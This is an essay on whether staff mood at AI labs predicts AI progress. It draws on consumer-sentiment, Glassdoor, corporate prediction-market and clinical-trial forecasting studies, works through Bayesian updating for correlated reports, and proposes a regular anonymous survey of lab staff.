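Nobody has recorded the mood inside an AI company every month for years, so we can't directly test whether it predicts anything. Researchers have run such tests on other groups, comparing households' confidence with their later spending, employees' opinions of their companies with later earnings, bets by Google and Ford staff with what happened, and medical researchers' hopes for their own trials with the results.

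### Does sentiment add anything to public data?

Economists have long asked whether it helps to know how people feel about the economy when official figures are already available. In the US, the University of Michigan and The Conference Board survey households every month about current conditions and their expectations, and turn the answers into indexes of consumer sentiment. Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox (1994), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?*, used a regression to test whether such an index improves forecasts of spending. Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang (2003), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?*, later applied the same method to retail sales in individual states. In simplified form, it is:

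spending growth = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + β₄S₄ + γZ + error

S₁ to S₄ are the values of the sentiment index in the previous four quarters, and Z stands for public data, such as past growth in income and spending. The economist first fits the equation without the sentiment terms and notes how much of the variation in spending growth it explains, then adds the sentiment terms and notes how much more it explains. If all four βs are zero, the sentiment index adds nothing to what the public data already explain.

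According to Garrett and colleagues, the 1994 study found that past sentiment alone explained about 14% of the variation in spending growth. Once the equation included public data, sentiment explained only another 3%, so most of what it seemed to predict was already in the public figures.

The result also depends on which public data the equation includes. In another study that Garrett and colleagues describe, the Michigan index no longer helped once the equation included interest rates and share prices, but The Conference Board's index still did. Similarly, an outsider who follows AI benchmarks closely should expect to learn less from lab mood than one who doesn't.

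Newer tests are no more encouraging. The Kansas City Fed's *Forecasting with Feelings* (2025) finds that forecasts for the past 30 years are much the same with or without sentiment. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) shows that even the simple correlation between the Michigan index and annual spending growth, which averaged 0.69 before 2020, is now close to zero.

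Part of the reason may be that the University of Michigan moved its survey from the telephone to the web in 2024, and people gave gloomier answers online. Similarly, a change in how outsiders hear about lab mood could look like a change in the mood itself. In January 2025, they heard about it mostly from posts on Twitter, and by late 2026 they were hearing about it from petitions and newspaper investigations.

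*Why Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Household Spending?* (2003) concludes that sentiment predicts spending because it foreshadows economic conditions, and that it probably isn't an independent cause of spending. If lab mood works the same way, outsiders can't learn anything about the models from a mood change caused by something unrelated to them, such as a share sale.

Forecasters could run the same regression on AI progress, with monthly growth in METR's time horizons in place of spending growth and a monthly rating of lab mood in place of the sentiment index. But reliably detecting an improvement of three percentage points can take about 250 observations by a standard statistical calculation, or more than 20 years of monthly ratings. Lab mood might add more than consumer sentiment does, because lab staff have seen results that the public hasn't, while most households know little about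 the economy that isn't in the news.

### What employees know about their companies

Employees of ordinary companies are more like lab staff, because they see things at work that outsiders don't. When they review their employer anonymously on the website Glassdoor, they can also include a prediction of how the business will do over the next six months. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2018) found that the average prediction helps forecast a company's operating performance, even after taking other information into account. The predictions were more informative when they came from a larger, more diverse and more knowledgeable group of employees.

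Glassdoor reviews also seem to contain information about financial risk. In *How Employee Voice Inform Firm Valuation*, Bams, Jiao and Piao (2025) studied credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. Ratings and reviews helped explain the price of this insurance even after the researchers accounted for the company's financial figures, whereas consumer sentiment only barely adds information beyond other data.

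Employees are better at predicting bad news than good news. *Are Online Employee Posts Solid Performance Indicators?*, an FIU Business article for which Huang discussed the study, describes employees as "especially prescient when things are going badly". This is probably because companies are quick to announce good news themselves, so employees have less to add.

Ordinary employees may also know things that their bosses don't. *The Information Asymmetry between Top Management and Rank-and-File Employees* compares employees' Glassdoor predictions with management's earnings forecasts. It starts from the idea that useful information is spread widely through a company and is hard for managers to collect. If that is right, it gives some support to the forum commenter who would ignore car companies' chief executives and listen to the workers.

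The employees' predictions also helped forecast share returns for companies that get less attention from analysts and investors. At closely watched companies, investors had probably already worked out most of what the employees knew. Few companies are watched as closely as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the lab staff posts that are easiest to find may also add the least new information.

Earnings are also a much easier target for prediction than breakthroughs. Many companies publish them on a regular schedule, using accounting rules that existed before anyone made a prediction. A company's prospects also differ from the pace of AI progress, so a low Glassdoor rating for an AI company doesn't necessarily mean that its models are improving slowly.

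### Bets at Google and Ford

In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the price of a bet on an outcome gives the group's estimate of how likely that outcome is. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets that companies had set up for their own staff. At Google, nearly 1,500 employees traded between 2005 and 2007, using play money they could exchange for raffle tickets. They bet on things like how many users Gmail would have and whether a project would finish on time.

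In a prediction market at Ford, staff bet on weekly sales of six car models, which the company's professional forecasters also predicted. The market's average squared error was about 25% smaller than the official forecast's. In a regression that included both forecasts, the market's got a weight of 0.67 and the official one 0.38, so each contained information that the other lacked. But even with 78 results to compare, a difference in accuracy this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. AI companies produce far fewer clear breakthroughs that outsiders can check.

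At Google, an expert, often the product's manager, chose ranges when setting up each market. The markets' squared errors were 27% smaller than those of the experts' ranges, and this time the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Google's staff were nevertheless too optimistic. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would reach about 65% of the time. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that in markets with two possible outcomes, staff priced the one that was better for Google at 46% on average. That was below the 65% guideline but still too high, since the better outcome happened only about 20% of the time.

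Google's staff were too optimistic even though the company was doing well. Its share price more than tripled over the period, and rose most in 2005, when its staff were also most overoptimistic. People at a company can expect too much of their own projects while investors expect too little of the company. Something similar may explain why several one-year forecasts by AI company leaders didn't come true while AI as a whole progressed faster than most people expected.

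Ford also asked staff which new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would be popular with focus groups. Staff were too optimistic about most of the features. But betting on a good outcome at Ford always meant buying, so the researchers couldn't separate optimism from a simple preference for buying. In the abstract of the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) mention an optimism bias only at Google.

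The mood at Google also changed for reasons that had little to do with the projects. When the company's share price rose by 2%, staff priced good outcomes three or four percentage points higher, and the effect disappeared within about two days. News about a project would presumably have affected prices for longer. Anthropic's staff have had a daily share price since November 2026, which gives outsiders one more reason to ignore a week of optimism there.

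Google's data also help show how much opinions spread between colleagues, which nobody has established for AI companies. If someone sitting ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. People on different floors of a building were no more alike in their bets than people in different cities. Google moved staff to new desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could check whether like-minded people were choosing to sit together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current and former neighbours, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. So neighbours were influencing each other, or at least sharing information. Enthusiasm among engineers from different offices of an AI lab is therefore better evidence of progress than enthusiasm among the same number who sit together.

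An AI company could run such a market, but probably not on the questions that matter most to outsiders. Google left some projects out of its markets because they were too secret, and avoided the goals that mattered most to its share price. Managers may also dislike the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it predicted trouble with a project. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate prediction markets as mixed.

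### Researchers' forecasts for their own trials

Leaders of clinical trials, like leaders of AI projects, know their work better than almost anyone and badly want it to succeed. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials for three probabilities: that the main result would be positive, that they would recruit as many patients as planned, and that the trial would close on time. The researchers got 740 replies and then waited for the trials' outcomes.

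The table covers the trials whose outcomes were known by the end of the study. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Researchers' Brier score | Brier score from using the base rate |
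|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closing on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The base rates came from earlier success rates for drugs and from thousands of other registered trials. Someone who knew nothing about a trial and just repeated the base rate would have predicted its main result as well as its leader did, and its recruitment and timing much better. Researchers have joked for years about optimistic recruitment forecasts. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, which says to divide the promised number of patients by at least ten.

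Yet the researchers had some sense of which trials would do better. If we pick one trial with a positive result and one without, the leader of the positive trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. The figure was 64% for recruitment, and for closing on time it was 55%, barely better than chance. Outsiders could make some use of the forecasts by correcting for the optimism. Subtracting the average overestimate, 16.3 percentage points, from every forecast of a positive result would lower the Brier score by 0.163², or about 0.03, to about 0.22. That is slightly better than always forecasting the base rate, though with only 104 trials the difference could be luck.

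Some of the exaggeration may be insincere. Researchers may have felt they should sound confident about their own trials, and they weren't rewarded for accuracy. Only one in six replied, so those who did may also be unrepresentative. And running a trial may not be what makes people optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurologists in which researchers involved in a trial were no more hopeful about the treatment than independent experts.

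The trial leaders made their forecasts within about six months of registering the trial, before they had any results. They were in a similar position to AI staff who are excited about a new method or a training run that has just begun, as Altman was when he talked up Orion in May 2024. Someone who has spent a week using a finished model has much better evidence. Researchers also define a trial's one main outcome in advance, but a lab whose new model disappoints on mathematics can still be excited about its coding.

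### When insiders add information

How biased employees' forecasts are depends heavily on what they are forecasting. When Google's staff bet on whether projects would finish on schedule, they overpriced the good outcome by about 24 percentage points. They showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products and were slightly too pessimistic about events outside the company. At Koch Industries, a third company in the study, 57 selected employees bet mainly on prices, economic statistics and politics. Their forecasts had almost no bias overall, and their squared errors were 8% to 9% smaller than those of the experts who had set up the questions.

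Outsiders mostly want to hear from lab staff about their own company's models, the subject they know best and are probably most biased about. Google's markets partly corrected for this bias by letting other colleagues bet against the project team. Members of the team and their friends tended to take the optimistic side. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more profit, although the 2008 analysis had found programmers in general too optimistic. The market also became more accurate over time, as people learned from their mistakes and the worst traders gave up. People who post about the mood in a lab lose nothing by being wrong, so there is less reason to expect the same improvement on Twitter.

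Bad news from insiders deserves extra weight. Glassdoor users predict bad news better than good news, and the Chicago Fed's *Trends in Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2009) reports that consumer sentiment also forecasts better when the economy is weak. Trial leaders who were very pessimistic about recruitment or timing were more accurate than their colleagues, but most trials missed their targets, so any pessimist would have done well. The testers' disappointment with Orion fits the pattern, but the alarm of late 2026 doesn't, because it was bad news about safety and, if anything, good news about capabilities.

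Insiders are least useful on timing. Trial leaders could tell promising trials from unpromising ones fairly well but could barely predict which would finish on time, and Google's staff were most over-optimistic about deadlines. If someone at an AI lab says a new approach looks better than the last one, that may be informative, but their estimate of when it will be ready mostly reflects optimism.

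The best informant at an AI company would therefore be an engineer who has used the new model but didn't help build it, and who compares it with the previous one. If several such engineers in different offices are disappointed, outsiders should probably expect less from the next release. A project leader's excitement before training has finished is little evidence of how good the model will be.

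## How far a report of lab mood should move a forecast

A good informant inside an AI company can tell an outsider whether to raise or lower a forecast. How far to move it depends mostly on how often people at the company sound the same way when nothing special is coming, and the informant may not mention that.

### One report

The rule for changing a forecast, which University of Dundee's *Updating odds* derives from Bayes' theorem, is:

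odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough within six months. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any AI company.

Now suppose the lab has excitable staff. Excited reports appear 90% of the time when a breakthrough is coming, but also 60% of the time when none is. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A report raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, which moves the chance of a breakthrough from 20% to 27%.

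If 20 out of 100 half-years lead to a breakthrough, and excited reports appear in 18 of those 20 and in 48 of the other 80, the outsider hears excited reports in 66 half-years. Only 18 of those 66, or 27%, lead to a breakthrough.

If the staff are level-headed, and sound excited only 15% of the time when no breakthrough is coming, the same report means much more:

| Staff | Excited before a breakthrough | Excited otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Chance after an excited report | Chance after silence |
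|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Level-headed | 90% | 15% | 6 | 60% | 3% |

Suppose an outsider doesn't know which kind of staff the lab has and thought both kinds equally likely before hearing an excited report. The chance of a breakthrough is then 38%, because excited reports would appear 37.5% of the time when no breakthrough is coming and are 2.4 times as likely when one is. This is lower than the average of 27% and 60%, about 44%, because excited reports come more often from excitable staff, so hearing one is a reason to suspect that the staff are excitable.

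Silence is also evidence. If the excitable staff say nothing, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and the chance of a breakthrough falls from 20% to about 6%. Silence lowers the chance this much only at a lab whose staff usually talk. At a secretive lab, where excited reports appear 20% of the time before a breakthrough and 15% of the time otherwise, silence lowers the chance only to 19%. If a lab tells its staff to stop posting before a big launch, silence could even suggest that a breakthrough is coming.

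People who follow AI news can easily forget about silence, because nobody reports it. With the excitable staff, there is an excited report in about two thirds of half-years, and each one raises the forecast by seven percentage points. Silence in the other third should lower it by 14 points, so the changes cancel out over time. Someone who raises their forecast after every excited report but never lowers it when the staff go quiet will become more and more confident for no good reason.

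The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, so an outsider's choice of what to count as a breakthrough can matter more than the report. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* assumes in its slow scenario that an advance as large as reasoning models comes only once every few years. One commenter thought such advances came at least every five years or so, while another listed seven in about ten years, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models). New methods are not quite the same as unexpected jumps in capability, but these counts give a rough range. If breakthroughs arrive at random, one every five years means a 10% chance in any six months, and seven in ten years means a 30% chance. A report from excitable staff would raise the 10% to 14% and the 30% to 39%.

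### Ten posts about one demonstration

Suppose ten employees post that they are stunned, and the outsider treats each post as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. This raises the outsider's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 20% to 94%.

That would be reasonable only if the ten had reached their opinions independently. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of linked sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When all the sources are equally good and equally linked, that smaller number is:

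effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For ten posts and an r of 0.8, the effective number of sources is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2.

Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same expression for forecasts stated as log odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication of ratios into addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. Ten independent posts therefore add log 1.5 ten times, while ten linked posts add it only 1.2 times. For the linked posts, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.2, or about 1.64, and the chance of a breakthrough is 29%.

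| Correlation (r) | Ten posts count as | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |

Even a weak correlation between the posts removes most of their combined weight as evidence. The effective number of posts can never exceed 1 ÷ r, so with an r of 0.8, a million posts count as 1.25 and still leave the chance at 29%.

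This correction is rough because Kahn assumed that experts state probabilities and that their errors follow a bell curve, whereas an employee either posts or doesn't. The right value of r for AI company staff is also unknown, though 0.8 is in line with what researchers have found elsewhere. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled why experts agree and found that it depends heavily on how closely related the pieces of evidence they all use are. They cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising page sales had an average correlation of 0.60.

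Those figures measure how similar the experts' answers were. Good experts agree partly because they are right, so their errors may be less correlated than their answers. An r of 0.8 could therefore be too high for engineers who tested a model separately, though it is probably too low for colleagues posting about the same demonstration.

Many people count a shared source more than once even when someone shows them exactly how the sources are linked. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann paid participants to guess the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these numbers. Another group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). This second group could work out the original numbers, but many participants averaged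 the four they saw and got about 9.9, because they had counted the 12 several times.

Most participants either corrected for the link completely or hardly at all. They rarely made the mistake when they saw only two messages, but made it more often when they saw more, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When Enke and Zimmermann showed people both kinds of information, so that the difference stood out, the vast majority answered correctly. This suggests that an outsider with a feed full of excited posts should first look for what the posts have in common.

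Knowing that independent sources are better evidence may not stop people from counting one source several times. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable. Hope can make this worse. In *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022), people received possibly repeated signals about how well they had done on an IQ test, and they were worse at suspecting a common source when the news was good. Someone who owns AI shares, or longs for a cure that AI might find, may likewise fail to suspect that ten cheerful posts share a source.

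### Evidence that is already public

An outsider can also count the same evidence twice after reading only one post. Suppose a lab publishes a striking benchmark result that is three times as likely if a breakthrough is coming as if one isn't. The outsider's forecast of a breakthrough rises from 20% to 43%. One of the lab's excitable staff then posts in amazement at the result. Multiplying the odds by another 1.5 for the post would raise the forecast to 53%, even though the post is a reaction to a result the outsider has already counted.

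But the benchmark result would have excited the staff anyway. After a result like that, they might post 90% of the time if a breakthrough is coming and 85% of the time if none is. The ratio is only 1.06, so the forecast should rise to 44%. The outsider should always compare how likely the report is with and without a breakthrough, given everything they already know.

Kahn puts what the experts and the listener all know into the starting forecast, so that it is counted only once. Each expert then contributes only the difference between their forecast and the starting one. If public results justify a starting forecast of 43% and an engineer also says 43%, the engineer has added nothing, however well informed they are. Kahn notes that explanations of how to combine independent experts often leave out this adjustment.

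An outsider should first update their forecast on public benchmarks and write down the result. They should then ask whether lab staff are more excited than the benchmarks alone would explain.

### Questions to ask about a report

Outsiders have to guess the likelihood ratio, so a figure like 1.5 or 6 is less precise than it looks. It can help to ask who is speaking, what they have seen, whether their mood has changed, what they lost by speaking, and whether people at a rival lab agree.

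An outsider can learn something about a speaker from their old posts. If the speaker was also thrilled in 80% of the half-years that weren't followed by a breakthrough, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.25, even if they were thrilled before every breakthrough. An anonymous poster who is always excited has a ratio of one, and so does a poster with no access to the lab.

What the speaker has seen matters even more. A specific account of how a finished model beat expectations would be rare before an ordinary release, but someone could say "things are going well" in almost any month. If the report doesn't make clear what the speaker saw, the outsider should use the likelihood ratio for a vague remark and not assume the most exciting possibility.

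A sudden change of mood can be strong evidence even if many breakthroughs happen without one. Suppose a lab's excitable staff go from bored to elated within a month before 45% of breakthroughs, but in only 15% of other half-years. The change is then three times as likely before a breakthrough, so seeing it raises the chance of one from 20% to 43%. A steady high mood at the same lab would raise the chance to only 27%.

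Costly acts can be even rarer. If a senior researcher gives up a fortune to issue a warning in 3% of the half-years before a breakthrough and 1% of other half-years, the ratio is again three. If such acts were equally common in both kinds of half-year, the ratio would be one, however sincere the researcher. Companies can make costly bets too. *What Indicators Should We Watch* treats continued rapid growth in data centre spending as a sign of the big companies' confidence, though outsiders can see much of that spending.

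Staff at a rival lab have seen different models, so suppose the correlation between the two labs is 0.3. One post from each then counts as 2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.5 sources, and raises the chance of a breakthrough to 32%, compared with 29% for ten correlated posts from one lab. This fits an older result, described by Broomell and Budescu, that adding an expert who thinks differently can be worth more than adding another very accurate one.

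By late July, *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number of companies is better evidence about the pace of progress than the number of signatures, although gossip of the kind Buck describes also spreads between companies.

A forecaster should use the answers together to choose one likelihood ratio. Multiplying separate ratios for each question would repeat the mistake with the ten posts, because the answers are correlated. For example, an employee who has used the new model is also more likely to have had a change in mood and to think speaking is worth the risk.

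### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements by asking the same staff the same questions every month and waiting to see what happens.

Some forecasters already rely on staff surveys that companies ran for other reasons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses Anthropic's surveys to estimate how fast AI's help with coding is growing. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months, so the gain above normal speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They accept that staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but argue that this matters little unless the bias has grown a lot.

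If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't change the measured growth. If the real gains were half as large as reported, 0.125 and 1.5, they would still have grown twelvefold. But if staff always add 0.2 to their answer, the real gains were 0.05 and 2.8, which is 56-fold growth. Anthropic also changed the question and the people it asked, so the bias may have changed too.

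Keeping the wording the same would remove part of this problem. METR's survey of technical workers used the same wording for the past, present and future, but respondents were relying on memory when they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. A monthly survey would record such estimates at the time.

There is already some support for regular surveys. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, and one is to survey staff about how they use AI and how much it helps. They consider this one of the more straightforward measures, and say that someone still has to design the questions and set a regular schedule. They suggest that outside organisations design the surveys. A study of lab mood could add four short questions:

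1. How fast is AI progressing compared with what you expected three months ago, from zero to ten?
2. Has any unreleased result surprised you this month, for better or worse?
3. Have you used your company's strongest internal model?
4. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each event on a fixed list will happen within six months?

The organisers would have to define the events before the first survey, so that nobody could decide afterwards that an ordinary release was what the staff had been excited about. One event could be that, at the end of the six months, the time horizon of the best public model is at least twice as long as the trend implied. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the trend alone gives a little over a threefold rise, so this event would require more than a sixfold rise.

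The organisers would then compare two sets of forecasts, one that only extends public trends and one that also uses the staff's answers. They could run the regression test that economists use for consumer sentiment, or compare Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts. In the worked example, someone who always says 20% would score 0.160. Using the staff's reports would lower this to 0.091 if the staff are level-headed, but only to 0.150 if they are excitable. The study should also include equally optimistic people outside the labs, to separate inside knowledge from optimism. It would also be useful to compare the share prices of AI companies relative to other technology companies, which a commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch* proposed as a sign of how close AGI is.

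Breakthroughs are too rare for a quick test. If the chance of one is 20% per half-year, it would take about 25 years to see ten. The organisers could learn faster from smaller surprises, for example by checking 20 benchmarks every quarter for unusually high scores. These results would be correlated, since one strong model can beat the trend on many benchmarks at once. If the correlation were 0.3, the same formula would make each quarter's 20 results equivalent to about three independent ones, or 12 a year. A few years of data might then be enough to detect a large effect, but not a small one.

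### Obstacles

The organisers would have to protect respondents while making sure that they worked at the labs. The nonprofit AIWI has attempted this in an anonymous survey about raising concerns, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels it can verify and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It also looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the form.

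A study of lab mood would have to follow the same people from month to month and distinguish between companies. Respondents could choose a private code and enter it each time, but a code, a company and a job title might together identify someone on a small team. The organisers would probably have to use broad job categories and accept less detailed results.

Companies would have their own reasons to refuse. Even without technical details, competitors would learn from a sudden jump in one lab's ratings that something had worked. For several other sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide figures. But an industry average would hide much of what outsiders want to know. If the mood at one of six equally weighted labs rose from six to nine while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only half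 a point.

Investors would trade on a published monthly figure for how Anthropic's staff feel about its unreleased models, so staff who own shares would have a reason to give positive answers. The company's lawyers might also object to publishing the figure.

The organisers could avoid much of this by keeping the answers sealed. An outside organisation could collect them every month, publish a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody changed them later, and release the results after a year or two. By then most of the models would be public and the answers would be of little use to competitors or traders. Forecasters couldn't use the survey in the meantime, but researchers could still check afterwards whether the answers had predicted anything.

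Companies could still forbid their staff to take part, and volunteers might be unusually enthusiastic or worried. The organisers could invite a random sample and report how many declined, but at least one company would have to supply a staff list. If the sealed answers beat the public trends, publishing later answers immediately might make them less accurate, because staff would know that investors, rivals and regulators were reading them.
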